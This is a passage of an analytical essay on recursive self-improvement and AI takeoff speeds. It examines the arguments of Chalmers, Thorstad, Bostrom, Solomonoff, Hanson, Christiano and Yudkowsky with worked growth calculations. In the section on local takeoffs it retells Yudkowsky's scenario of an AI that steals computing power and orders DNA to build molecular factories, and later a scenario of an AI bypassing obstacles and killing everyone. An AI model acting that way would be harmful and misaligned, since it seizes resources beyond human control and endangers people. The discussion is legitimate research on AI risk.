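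Research on AI software may avoid much of the delay, because its experiments run on computers. Researchers can test a new learning method by training a system with it and measuring the results, without making a chip or growing a cell. In his reply to Chollet, Yudkowsky pointed out that programs had recently become much better at the board game Go in a short time, without any program redesigning itself. The example fits here because a program can play millions of games of Go against itself in days, and a simulation that follows the rules leaves nothing out.

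Most skills are harder to test than Go. To find out whether a program gives good medical advice, researchers eventually have to see what happens to patients. The abilities that matter most for recursive self-improvement, programming and training AI systems, are easier to measure inside a computer.

Software experiments still take time, and the available compute limits how many experiments researchers can run. If a training run takes 90 days, even a designer who thinks a million times faster has to wait for it, just as the chip designer waits for the factory. But better software can shorten the run. A method that halves the necessary computation cuts the wait to 45 days on the same machines, and the next experiment can use it too.

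## Whether smarter designers make still smarter successors

Fast experiments help only a designer that keeps finding improvements to test. Good assumed that every machine in the series would find them. Chalmers made this an explicit premise, and in his reply to commentators he said that the success of his argument may depend largely on it.

### Chalmers's induction

Chalmers gives the name AI₁ to the first machine more intelligent than any human, and AI₀ to its creator, whether a person or another machine. He calls the difference in intelligence between them δ (delta). A later machine counts as AI₂ only if AI₁ created it and it exceeds AI₁ by at least δ. The same rule defines AI₃, AI₄ and so on. The argument runs:

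1. If a machine more intelligent than any human exists, there is an AI₁.
2. Whenever a machine in the series exists, the next one will follow, absent defeaters.
3. If the series never ends, it will reach AI++, a machine far above the human level.
4. So if there is a machine more intelligent than any human, there will be AI++, absent defeaters.

The first premise is true by definition, and the third holds if enough steps of size δ cover the distance from AI₁ to AI++. Only the second needs support. AI₀ created AI₁. Since AI₁ is more intelligent than AI₀ by δ, the best machine it can create should be at least δ better than the best machine AI₀ could create. AI₀'s best was at least as good as AI₁, so the new machine is at least δ above AI₁, which makes it AI₂. The same reasoning with AI₂ as the designer gives AI₃, and mathematical induction extends it to every later machine in the sequence.

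The proportionality thesis is what justifies the word "should" in that reasoning. Definitions and logic supply everything else, and mechanism leaves the thesis open.

Chalmers notes that the thesis only has to hold for one type of machine, for one value of δ, and for as many rounds as it takes to reach AI++, perhaps 100.

### How fast the gains shrink

Chalmers suggests treating δ as a ratio and AI++ as some fixed multiple of human intelligence, such as 100. If every machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer, intelligence after *n* generations is 1.1ⁿ times the starting level. It passes 100 times the starting level at the 49th generation.

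He also describes how the thesis could fail. A gain of 10 per cent might lead to a gain of only 5 per cent in the next generation, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. The total is then

1.1 × 1.05 × 1.025 × 1.0125 × … ≈ 1.21,

so the series never gets more than about 21 per cent above its starting level, however many machines it contains.

Between these two cases, the result is very sensitive to how quickly the gains shrink. The first gain in each row of the table is 10 per cent.

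| Shrinkage of the gain per generation | Highest level the series approaches (start = 1) | Generation that passes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | No limit | 49th |
| 1 per cent | About 17,000 | 65th |
| 5 per cent | About 7 | Never |
| 10 per cent | About 2.7 | Never |
| 50 per cent | About 1.21 | Never |

An explosion can therefore happen even with some diminishing returns. If each gain is 99 per cent of the last, the machines need only 16 more generations to pass a hundredfold increase than they would if gains stayed constant. If each gain is 95 per cent of the last, they level off at seven times the starting level. Nobody has data that could show in advance which case would apply.

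The absence of a ceiling doesn't guarantee an explosion either. If the first gain is 10 per cent and later gains are a half of that, a third of that, a quarter of that and so on, intelligence eventually exceeds any level. But reaching 100 times the starting level would take about 6 × 10¹⁹ generations, or nearly two trillion years at one generation a second.

Drew McDermott argued that the induction is unsound because a series of ever smaller increases can approach a limit. Chalmers replied that McDermott had overlooked the definition of δ, which is the same for every generation. In the series 10, 5, 2.5 per cent, the second machine improves on the first by too little to count as AI₂, so the series is not the kind the argument describes.

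Chalmers is right about the logic, but the definition only determines which machines count as AI₂, not whether machines will improve. McDermott can now say that no AI₂ will exist, which, as Chalmers acknowledges, denies the second premise. Chalmers was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his article concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

### Whether intelligence is one quantity

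These calculations assume that intelligence can be measured as a number. Dennett objected that any measure people devise would be so human-centred that it would distort what it was supposed to measure. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something people care about, so an explosion by that measure would still matter.

Kelly and Cegłowski have a more basic doubt. In the essay discussed above, Kelly denies that intelligence is a single dimension, so he considers the phrase "smarter than humans" meaningless. Cegłowski complains that we can hardly define intelligence except by pointing to ourselves, so we don't know whether it is a quantity that anything could maximise. If one machine is better at proofs and another at planning, there may be no fact about which is more intelligent, and so none about whether the second is δ above the first.

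Even if everyone agreed on how to rank machines, they could still disagree about the size of the steps between them. Chalmers points out that if the argument succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version of it. For example, a series of machines might score 1, 1.1, 1.21 and so on, without limit. If each score is replaced by 2 minus 1 divided by the old score, the same machines score 1, 1.09, 1.17 and so on, and none reaches 2. The machines stay in the same order, but their scores now level off instead of exploding.

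IQ doesn't settle which scale is right, because an IQ score only places a person relative to other people. Someone who scores 150 is not one and a half times as intelligent as someone who scores 100. Chalmers's first answer is to consider only measures that fit our intuitive sense of intelligence well enough for the conclusion to mean what it seems to. That excludes perverse scales, but we can't reliably judge by intuition whether one machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than another.

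### Replacing intelligence with G and H

Chalmers's better answer is to replace intelligence with two capacities. G is a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming, and H is one that people care about, such as scientific reasoning.

He defines G′ as the highest level of G that a system can create in another system. G is self-amplifying, starting from us, if two conditions hold. We can create systems with more G than we have, and among the systems that follow, G′ rises at least in proportion to G. Let human programming ability be 1 and suppose that the best programmer we can build scores 1.2. That machine has 1.2 times our G, so its G′ must be at least 1.2 times ours:

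1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44.

The next machine can therefore build one that scores at least 1.2 × 1.44 ≈ 1.73. Each generation multiplies G by at least the ratio of the first machine's G to ours.

The connection between G and H can be much looser, since Chalmers requires only that a high enough level of G brings any given level of H. If a hundredfold rise in H needs a thousandfold rise in G, and each generation adds 10 per cent to G, the process takes 73 generations instead of 49. The best programmers might not even have H themselves, as long as they can build systems that do. Chalmers doubts, for example, that better designers would be happier, but finds it somewhat more plausible that they could create happier systems.

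This repair removes the dispute about what intelligence is, but not the problem of scale. G′ has to rise in proportion to G, so the result still depends on the units used to measure them. But some abilities have natural units. If one machine can train a model to a given standard with half the computation another needs, it is twice as efficient by a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's intuitions.

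To find out whether programming is self-amplifying, researchers could give machines of different programming ability equal computing power and equal human help, and ask each to build a successor. If the thesis is right, a machine 10 per cent better at programming will build a successor at least 10 per cent better than its rival's. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) proposes a related criterion. A system shows "recursive gain" if it helps to build a successor that needs less work for the next improvement of similar size, or that gets a bigger improvement from the same resources. Recursive self-improvement requires such gains to continue along a whole sequence of systems.

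The link between G and H needs a different test. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but Chalmers warns that this correlation may not extend to machines. Comparing successive models from one company would not settle this, because a larger training run can improve both programming and chemistry without either helping the other. Researchers would need to improve only a machine's programming skill, then check whether it had become better at chemistry or at building systems that do chemistry.

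### Turing and the superteacher

Chalmers supports the proportionality thesis with one historical example. The difference in design ability between Turing and an average person is relatively small, he says, but Turing designed a computer while the average person designs nothing of importance. He therefore expects a 10 per cent gain in the relevant abilities to lead to breakthroughs, which would make the next generation's gain well over 10 per cent.

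The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, identifies several weaknesses in the example. It is a single data point from the earliest years of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. It also relies on a step from intelligence to design ability, although some of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer. And it isn't obvious that the difference in design ability was small, since Turing's achievement is evidence that it was large.

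Another weakness of the example, which seems decisive, is that Turing's computers designed nothing, while the thesis is about designers whose products are better designers. The example shows only that a cleverer person can make a much more valuable machine.

Chalmers reports a good test of his argument. After a discussion at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience suggested that the same reasoning might apply to teaching. A superteacher would be someone we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Since teaching teachers is a kind of teaching, a superteacher could produce even better teachers, and there would be a "teaching explosion".

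Teachers have trained other teachers for thousands of years without an explosion in teaching ability. Chalmers suggests that a teacher who is 10 per cent better may not make pupils 10 per cent better, and that the capacity of the pupils' brains may limit the process. An AI designer can change the capacity of the system it designs, so machines might escape that limit. But the argument has the same form in both cases, so its form alone can't show that either explosion will happen.

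The AI researcher Toby Walsh makes a similar objection in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). He argues that most AI systems have improved quickly at first and then with great difficulty. Problems may also get harder faster than the machines improve, an effect that Paul Allen, the co-founder of Microsoft, called the "complexity brake". Walsh also complains that believers in an explosion confuse being good at a task with being able to get better at it. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017), a reply to Walsh, answers this complaint by citing Chalmers's induction. It notes that the induction assumes the proportionality thesis, which is the missing premise, but gives no support for that thesis.

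Chalmers also argues that if returns do diminish, a machine near the limit of intelligence might still run very fast and exist in many copies. He imagines a being that achieves in one second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project achieved in five years. Such a being would be very powerful even if its thoughts were no cleverer than theirs. This is a serious possibility, but it does not depend on each generation designing a more intelligent one.

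### Thorstad's case against the growth claim

Thorstad's article is the most detailed published attack on the growth claim. He divides the singularity hypothesis into three parts: a quantity, the general intelligence of artificial agents; a claim that this quantity will grow at an accelerating rate through self-improvement; and a claim that the growth will end in a fundamental break in human history. He grants, for the sake of argument, that general intelligence is a sound concept and that machines may approach the human level, but he disputes the claim of accelerating growth.

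Thorstad points out how much growth the hypothesis requires. At 2 per cent a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even if it doubled every two years, that would take twenty years. Many advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising and the quantity approaches infinity at a finite time. In a model from Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months.

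Growth of this kind can also stop. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted population growth to a hyperbolic curve that reached infinity in 2026, but the population is now only a little over eight billion. Thorstad concludes that a defender must show both that growth will be fast and that it will stay fast while intelligence rises by several orders of magnitude. He regards this as an extraordinary claim that needs extraordinary evidence.

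His most important argument is that good ideas become harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easiest fish are caught first and each later catch takes longer. In the 1950s, a billion inflation-adjusted dollars of drug research produced more than forty US-approved drugs. By the 2000s, the same amount produced less than one. Rich countries raised spending on agricultural research by over 60 per cent between 1971 and 1991, while growth in crop yields fell by 15 per cent.

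Computer hardware is the example closest to AI. Thorstad takes his figures from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues (2020), who studied the research effort behind Moore's law. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen, so chips kept improving at a steady rate only because companies put about eighteen times as much effort into each doubling.

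Thorstad anticipates the reply that machine researchers would be exempt. He accepts that they might cope better with a growing body of knowledge, but says that the easily found ideas run out no matter who is looking for them. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) builds a similar distinction into a mathematical model. Its "recursive gain" represents how much a better AI improves later research, and its "frontier hardness" represents how much less productive direct work on improvements becomes as capability advances. The proportionality thesis depends on both, since it holds only if better designers make up for harder problems.

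The hardware figures illustrate why both matter. At one doubling every two years, there were about 21 doublings between 1971 and 2014. Effort rose eighteenfold over that time, so each doubling took about 14 per cent more effort than the one before. With human researchers, this required a huge expansion of the industry. If machines did the research, the doublings would come faster and faster if each one let them do 20 per cent more research, but would slow down if it let them do only 10 per cent more. Bloom's figures measure how quickly the problem gets harder, but not how quickly machine researchers would improve. *From Grind to Grasp* argues more generally that progress can speed up in calendar time even as each improvement takes more work, if more contributors work in parallel and share their results.

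### Bottlenecks and physical limits

Thorstad also argues that a single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, as when a chip designer has to wait for the factory. If programmers can speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm's work without limit but can't speed up the rest, the algorithm will run at most ten times as fast. Researchers have worked on search methods and neural networks for decades, so some may be close to the best possible performance. Better hardware requires mines, power stations and factories, and he finds it implausible that all of these could become thousands of times more efficient overnight.

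Such delays can stretch a take-off over years without stopping it. A limit on algorithms would be more damaging because it would end the improvements, but Thorstad offers it only as a possibility.

Thorstad bases his physical constraints on the decline of Moore's law. Crowding more transistors onto a chip makes it harder to supply power without overheating, new factories cost billions of dollars, and the best transistors are only about ten atoms across. He infers that any method of improving AI will eventually run into resource limits and physical laws. Chalmers agrees that most feedback loops in nature run out of some resource, such as energy, but he expects the foreseeable supply to last for many generations of machines. The limits on today's chips are much closer than Landauer's limit, so computers could keep improving after transistors stop shrinking. Finding another kind of computer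 might take a long time, though, and Thorstad expects growth to slow in the meantime.

### Bostrom's equation

Bostrom's argument for an explosion uses a simple equation:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance.

Optimization power is the amount of design effort, weighted by its quality. Recalcitrance is the effort needed to add one more unit of intelligence. Suppose that optimization power is proportional to the machine's intelligence, *I*. If recalcitrance stays constant, then

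d*I*/d*t* = *kI*,

where *k* is a constant, and intelligence grows exponentially, like reinvested savings. If recalcitrance falls in proportion to 1/*I*, then

d*I*/d*t* = *kI*², so that *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *kI*₀*t*),

where *I*₀ is the starting level. This is hyperbolic growth, and it reaches infinity when *t* = 1/(*kI*₀).

Bostrom gives five reasons to expect low recalcitrance. Three are that engineers could quickly simplify a brain emulation once they had one, that a machine could absorb more text, perhaps the whole Library of Congress, and that it could run on more hardware. Thorstad accepts that these improvements are plausible but sees no reason why they should continue all the way to superintelligence. He observes that humanity already has the Library of Congress, and it has "only taken us so far". The other two reasons are that one clever software insight might be all that is missing,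 and that a machine might become able to apply general reasoning to its own improvement. Thorstad says these restate the hope of an explosion without adding evidence.

Bostrom uses history to support the idea that recalcitrance falls. He supposes that systems double in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, which he says would roughly match Moore's law and software advances. If each doubling takes the same effort but adds twice as much capacity as the last, the effort per unit of capacity must fall as 1/*I*. Thorstad replies that effort rose eighteenfold, and concludes that recalcitrance has increased.

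That conclusion doesn't follow from Bostrom's definition, which concerns the effort per unit, not per doubling. By 2014 each doubling took eighteen times as much effort as in 1971, but it also added about three million times as many transistors. The effort per added transistor therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000. If intelligence were proportional to the number of transistors, recalcitrance would have fallen almost as steeply as Bostrom assumed, and his equation would still give hyperbolic growth.

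Thorstad's stronger objection is that intelligence is not proportional to the number of transistors. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022. Anyone who treats the two as proportional must say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent, and explain what that means. He cites a survey by Neil Thompson and colleagues, who found that exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling.

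This is good evidence that more hardware alone does not produce equal gains in performance, but "linear" again depends on the scale. Chess and Go players have Elo ratings, on which a 400-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about ten to one. A program that gains 400 points every few years improves linearly in Elo, but its odds against a fixed opponent rise about tenfold each time, which is exponential growth. Neither Elo nor odds measure how much better the program would be at designing its successor, so a direct measurement of G′ would be more useful than another chart of hardware or test scores.

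Thorstad (2022) called the growth assumptions "implausible" in an earlier working paper of the same title, but "undersupported" in the published abstract. The later word fits his evidence better. He shows that Chalmers and Bostrom have not established sustained growth in the ability to design better machines, and his examples from drugs, farming and chips make it reasonable to expect diminishing returns. However, the examples do not show that returns would diminish fast enough to prevent an explosion.

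### Replies to Thorstad

The philosopher Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson, of the research organisation Forethought, replied to Thorstad and other critics in *Rebooting the singularity*. They distinguish a strong version of the hypothesis from a weak one, and argue that the weak version is nearly as worrying for safety and much easier to defend. They also use evidence about machine learning to argue that strong growth is plausible, and model the conditions for it mathematically.

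In the discussion of their paper on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic doubted that doubling the computing power would double the useful research, since copies of one AI system are identical, while new human colleagues bring different ideas and training. One of the authors replied with the example of an imaginary researcher called Ava. The author argued that a company that keeps hiring has to take less talented people than it already has, but a company that could copy Ava would get someone as good every time, and the copies could retrain and develop new ideas. The critic accepted this for a few copies but predicted that a company full of Avas would become a "groupthink factory" where everyone had the same blind spots.

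Copying an AI designer avoids the shortage of talent that slows human research, and engineers could train the copies differently to make them less alike. But copies that share a blind spot may all miss an idea needed to design the next generation.

*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* concludes that the most extreme take-offs are highly improbable, but that it is credible that recursive self-improvement could quickly change AI capabilities in ways that matter for safety.

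These replies show that there could be danger without a full explosion. A process that levelled off at seven times its starting level, like the one in the table above, might be dangerous if it happened quickly. But it would fall far short of AI++, so evidence for a weak version of the explosion is not evidence that the induction continues for as long as Chalmers's argument needs.

### What human evolution suggests

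On the other side, Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, looks for evidence about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much a system gains from investing in its thinking ability when it uses those gains to improve its thinking further. He considers human evolution, Moore's law and the history of chess programs, and acknowledges that people dispute how to interpret all three.

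The argument from evolution begins with the drawbacks of a large brain. A human brain uses about a fifth of the body's energy at rest, and a large head makes birth dangerous. Natural selection favours a larger brain only when it helps an animal leave more descendants despite these drawbacks. Our ancestors' brains started at about the size of a chimpanzee's and roughly tripled over about three million years, so the benefits of additional brain tissue must have continued to outweigh the drawbacks during that period.

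If the benefits of thinking had diminished sharply above the level of an ape, brains should have stopped growing much earlier. Yudkowsky suggests that the returns instead increased, presumably because better wiring made each additional piece of brain tissue more useful, just as a better algorithm can make it worthwhile to buy more hardware. Evolution kept selecting among random variations and didn't become a better designer, yet it got from an ape's brain to a human one without any sign that each step needed vastly more selection than the last.

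This is some evidence against the view that intelligence becomes rapidly harder to improve just below the human level. It also balances Thorstad's examples, which all come from industries that had already had decades of intensive research.

But evolution selects for leaving more descendants, which can happen without much gain in intelligence. Trees in a forest grow tall because their neighbours do, and a tree benefits greatly from being slightly taller than the one beside it. If our ancestors competed mainly to outwit each other, a slightly cleverer individual might likewise have had many more children. Selection would then have favoured bigger brains even as the absolute gains in thinking shrank.

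Evolution is also a poor test of the proportionality thesis, because our ancestors did not design their descendants' brains. Their history is evidence about frontier hardness, the difficulty of making a better mind, but provides almost none about whether a better mind would be a proportionately better designer. It covers only a threefold increase in brain size, and human brains have not grown for at least the last 100,000 years. The energy needs of larger brains or the danger of childbirth may have stopped the growth, in which case machines could go further. Alternatively, additional tissue may have stopped being useful enough, which would mean that the high returns seen up to the human level had begun to decline.

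## What would make a take-off fast and local

Chalmers's induction is over generations of machines and doesn't specify how long each generation takes. With constant gains of 10 per cent per generation, the 49th generation passes a hundred times the starting level, but it might arrive in two years or in two million. The argument for a hard take-off therefore requires a further premise about how quickly generations follow one another.

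### How long each generation takes

Suppose every machine improves on its designer by 10 per cent and the first generation takes a year. If each later generation takes half as long as the last, all 49 are complete within two years. If each takes a year, the series takes 49 years, which gives people decades to respond. If each takes twice as long as the last, only six are complete after a hundred years, and the machines are then about 1.8 times as intelligent as at the start. The 49th would arrive after more than 500 trillion years.

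The halving series soon becomes absurd, because its 25th generation has about two seconds to design, build and test a successor. In practice, each generation would need some minimum time. A minimum of a day raises the total only slightly, to about 2.1 years, but a minimum of a month raises it to more than five and a half years, because 45 of the 49 generations then take a month each.

For the series to fit into one year, each generation must take about a week on average. If the gains were larger, with each machine twice as intelligent as its designer, seven generations would be enough and each could take seven weeks.

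The first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in 1942, shows how much the speed of a chain reaction depends on the delay between generations. In his 2013 paper, Yudkowsky notes that each neutron led on average to 1.0006 others, and that the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The rise was this slow because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came late, from fission products that took time to break down. If none had come late, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second with the same average.

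Yudkowsky's hard take-off depends on a similar lack of delay. He imagines an AI that rewrites its own software or gets access to many more servers, so it can use its gains to improve further without waiting for a new chip factory. But once the AI has all the servers it can get, it must keep finding better software or start building hardware to continue improving.

### The speed explosion

Generations might become shorter because the designers run faster, as in the speed explosion described earlier, where each doubling of speed takes half as long as the last. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) calls Yudkowsky's 1996 version of this argument the most compelling one for a singularity.

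A speed explosion doesn't require any gain in intelligence, but Chalmers thinks it would work well together with an intelligence explosion. If each generation of designers takes two years of its own time to produce a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent, infinitely many generations fit into four calendar years, and both speed and intelligence increase beyond any finite level.

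Yudkowsky did not regard his version as a forecast. In *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, a mailing-list reply to Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky (1998) said he had meant it as an illustration of positive feedback and "not a technical argument". He saw no justification for assuming that the doublings would continue forever, or that AI researchers would have exactly the abilities of human ones. But he thought the story left out faster routes, such as gains in intelligence, and he expected a singularity within a year of the first machine with superhuman scientific ability.

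Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, had a different mechanism in mind. His machines multiply instead of speeding up. As computers get cheaper, a fixed budget buys more artificial computer scientists, who make computers cheaper still. He wrote this as two equations:

d*c*/d*t* = *Rx* and d(ln *x*)/d*t* = *Ac*.

Here *c* is the size of the research community, people and machines together, and *x* is the computing power that a dollar buys. Both start at 1. *R* is the rate of spending on new machines, and *A* is about 0.173, which makes *x* double every four years as long as *c* stays at 1. Together the equations give

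d*c*/d*t* = *A*(*c*² − 1)/2 + *R*,

and because of the squared term, *c* becomes infinite in a finite time for any positive *R*. If the yearly budget would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to a tenth of the human community, this takes about eleven years. Ten times the budget shortens it to about four and a half years, and a tenth of the budget lengthens it to more than 21.

In the eleven-year case, the community takes a little over five years to double and nearly ten to reach ten times its original size. It then grows from ten times to a hundred times its original size in about one year. The growth is continuous, and the same two equations hold throughout.

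Solomonoff did not believe in the infinity. He wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid nearby, and he settled for a growth factor of at least 100. His most doubtful assumption is that a fixed amount of research always produces the next doubling. He knew that past doublings had depended on wholly new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits, and said that he had only faith that others would follow. Thorstad cites an eighteenfold rise in the effort per doubling in semiconductors, which is evidence against the assumption.

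Hutter asks whether anyone would notice a pure speed explosion. If engineers double the speed of a simulated town, including its people, clocks and weather, the inhabitants still have the same number of thoughts per tick of their clocks. The only change they notice is that the world outside seems to slow down. Observers outside see the town speed up. For a while they can record it and play it back slowly, but they fall further behind and eventually can't follow what is happening. Hutter concludes that an explosion might go unobserved by those inside it and those outside.

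The result changes if only part of the simulation speeds up. If an inhabitant speeds up but their surroundings do not, they have more time to consider each observation and should make better decisions. If the surroundings speed up instead, the inhabitant gets more information for each decision but less time to consider it. Hutter suspects both gains have limits. Running more inhabitants at the old speed makes no individual more intelligent, although the society might produce more inventions per year, as in Solomonoff's model.

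Hutter's argument is a good reason not to call every speed-up an intelligence explosion, but it is less reassuring for people outside the computer. Engineers in the computer who think a thousand times faster than we do would get through a year of thought in under nine hours. A rival company or government would have little reason to care that those engineers felt no change themselves.

### The growth equation

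Many of these possibilities fit into one equation for intelligence, *I*:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*ᵏ.

The constant *c*, which here no longer stands for Solomonoff's research community, sets how fast growth starts, and the exponent *k* sets how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. The exponential and hyperbolic growth derived earlier from Bostrom's equation are the cases *k* = 1 and *k* = 2. Growth is slower than exponential whenever *k* is below 1. If *k* is above 1, intelligence reaches infinity in a finite time, so the equation must fail before then. For large communities, Solomonoff's model behaves like the case *k* = 2.

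The table starts every case at *I* = 1, with growth of 10 per cent a year.

| *k* | Years to double | Years to reach 100 | Years to infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| ½ | 8.3 | 180 | Never |
| 1 | 6.9 | 46 | Never |
| 1.1 | 6.7 | 37 | 100 |
| 2 | 5 | 9.9 | 10 |

The four cases are hard to tell apart during the first doubling, so early data would be little help in identifying which one applies. An exponent above 1 does not guarantee a hard take-off, since the hundredfold rise takes 37 years when *k* = 1.1. The rise can also be rapid with an exponent below 1. If *k* = ½ and *c* is a hundred times larger, the machines reach 100 in 1.8 years.

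If each of the 49 generations takes half as long as the one before, the exponent *k* is about 8.3, which is a very strong assumption. If instead a machine that is 10 per cent more intelligent does the same design work in 1/1.1 of the time, *k* is 2. The 49 generations then take about eleven years if the first takes one year.

### Bostrom's three speeds

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls a take-off slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes, hours or days. A slow take-off would leave time for new policies and institutions, a moderate one would leave time for some response but little for testing it, and a fast one would leave almost no time to respond. Most writers use "hard take-off" for his fast case and the shorter part of his moderate one. Brundage (2015) writes in *Taking superintelligence seriously*, a review of the book,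 that Bostrom does not rule out a slow take-off but thinks the other two deserve serious attention.

According to Bostrom, the speed of a take-off depends on the ratio of optimization power (the design effort) to recalcitrance (the difficulty of improvement). He expects the effort to rise at a "crossover", the point at which an AI contributes more to its own improvement than its developers do.

Suppose that the developers supply nine units of effort a year and the AI supplies one for each unit of its own intelligence, which starts at 1. If ten units of effort always raise its intelligence by one, the crossover comes after about six years, when the AI's intelligence reaches 9 and its effort matches the developers'. Its intelligence reaches 100 after about 24 years, compared with 110 years if the developers had worked alone.

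This is a large acceleration but not a hard take-off. The AI's intelligence grows at 20 per cent a year at the crossover, and its growth rate then falls towards 10 per cent. A fast rise requires recalcitrance to be low already at the crossover or to fall afterwards. Brundage also cites the researcher Katja Grace, who found surprisingly little evidence that more funding makes a technology improve faster. If effort affects progress only weakly, a sudden increase in effort will speed up progress less than Bostrom's ratio implies.

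### One project or the whole world

A take-off is local if it is confined to one project that leaves everyone else behind. A take-off can be fast without being local. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about this in a series of blog posts in 2008, later collected as a book, and each tried to identify where they disagreed.

Hutter quotes Hanson's estimate that the world economy doubled every 250,000 years before farming, every 900 years after it and every fifteen years since the Industrial Revolution. Hanson argues that a similar change due to AI could shorten the doubling time to a month, or possibly a week. But he expects the growth to involve the whole economy. In a 2014 post that Brundage quotes, he describes intelligence as a name for being good at many mental tasks by having many good modules, so "there's no one place to improve it".

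Yudkowsky replies that history is a poor guide. People used the gains from farming, science and computers to make more discoveries, but they could not use them to enlarge their brains, speed up their neurons or rewrite the methods their brains use. An AI could make such changes to itself, so he expects its growth to be much faster than any human economy's. In his example, a single AI buys or steals computing power, works out how proteins fold and emails DNA sequences to laboratories, some of which deliver within 72 hours. It then uses the proteins to build its own molecular factories.

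How large a lead becomes depends partly on the growth equation. Suppose two projects follow the same curve, one a month behind the other, and neither learns from its rival. If *k* = 1 and capability doubles every year, the leader stays about 6 per cent ahead. If *k* is below 1, the gap shrinks relative to what both have achieved. If *k* = 2, the leader's curve eventually reaches infinity. A year before that point the leader is 8 per cent ahead, a month before it is twice as capable, and three days before it is eleven times as capable. A small lead can therefore become decisive without any secret breakthrough, but only if growth continues almost to the point where the equation fails.

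Sharing research makes a fast, local take-off less likely. If a project does 1 per cent of the world's AI research and everyone can use everyone else's results, doubling its productivity speeds up the whole field by 1 per cent. To do as much research as the rest of the world combined, it would have to become 99 times as productive. Hanson stressed how much projects gain by exchanging ideas and parts. A project that keeps its discoveries secret may lose access to other people's.

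In an afterthought to his essay, however, Solomonoff argued that *n* times the computing capacity in one machine should yield much more than *n* times the science, because the machine's parts can share everything in detail, while human colleagues have to talk. If so, one large project would outperform many small ones with the same total capacity.

Hanson's claim about modules looks weaker than it did in 2014, since training one large network can improve its programming, translation and general knowledge together. Such broad improvement is better evidence for a fast take-off than for a local one, because rivals who learn the training method can achieve it too.

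### Weaker machines first

Paul Christiano took over much of Hanson's side of the argument. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds* revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones. Its central argument is that a worse version of a technology is easier to build than a better one, so before anybody builds an extremely powerful AI, somebody will build a slightly less powerful one that will change the world almost as much.

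Machines that are slow and clumsy at recursive self-improvement should exist before any that do it well, so the first good self-improver would enter a world that its weaker predecessors had already changed. *MIRI conversations technology forecasting and gradualism* describes the result as a continuous increase in both investment and capabilities.

Christiano made this testable by predicting that world output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Annual growth would therefore reach about 19 per cent before it reached 100 per cent. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* nevertheless puts his probability for a fast take-off at about a third.

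The past mostly fits the pattern, with one possible exception. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, looked for cases in which output doubled without first having doubled over a period four times as long. The beginning of agriculture, around 9000 BC, may be one, since an earlier doubling over 24,000 years seems unlikely, but records from that time are sparse.

Yudkowsky answered the post point by point in a September 2021 chat, which continued as a discussion with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021). He accepts that every powerful AI will have a slightly weaker predecessor but denies that the predecessor must have nearly the same effect. An hour before the Chicago reactor became self-sustaining, it was close to that point but produced very little power. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, contained few new ideas compared with earlier AI,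 yet it broke the trend in Go performance. He also asks which company had 95 per cent of Amazon's ideas and reached a tenth of its value.

These examples refute a general rule that small differences in technology have small effects, but they are less convincing about AI. Few companies had invested heavily in Go programs before AlphaGo, whereas many now compete to make general AI systems slightly better and sell each improvement. Investors in a crowded field have strong reasons to look for the intermediate steps that a small group might skip.

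Yudkowsky and Christiano also disagree about what the difference between humans and chimpanzees implies for AI. The two species have similar brains, but only humans build reactors, which looks like a sudden jump in ability. Yudkowsky takes this to show that a modest change to a brain can extend its abilities to many new areas at once. AI developers might come across a similar change. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for technological ability, while AI developers will be, so AI should improve at technology more smoothly. The comparison does show that a modest change can have broad effects, but developers who test their systems constantly might notice partial versions of such a change long before its full effect.

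Yudkowsky has a stronger objection to the test itself, which is that output depends on regulations and habits as well as on what AI can do. Designing a vaccine in an hour instead of a day hardly helps if approval takes most of the time. He expects growth to stay at about 5 per cent a year until an AI powerful enough to bypass such obstacles suddenly kills everyone. In that scenario, capabilities could rise smoothly without any warning sign in output.

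Even smooth growth in output can fail the test. If output follows the growth equation with *k* = 2, each doubling takes half as long as the one before, for example eight years, then four, two and one. With *k* = 4, each takes an eighth as long, so an eight-year doubling is followed by a one-year doubling and then by one that takes less than seven weeks. On such curves, a four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins only if *k* is 3 or less.

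### Smooth but fast

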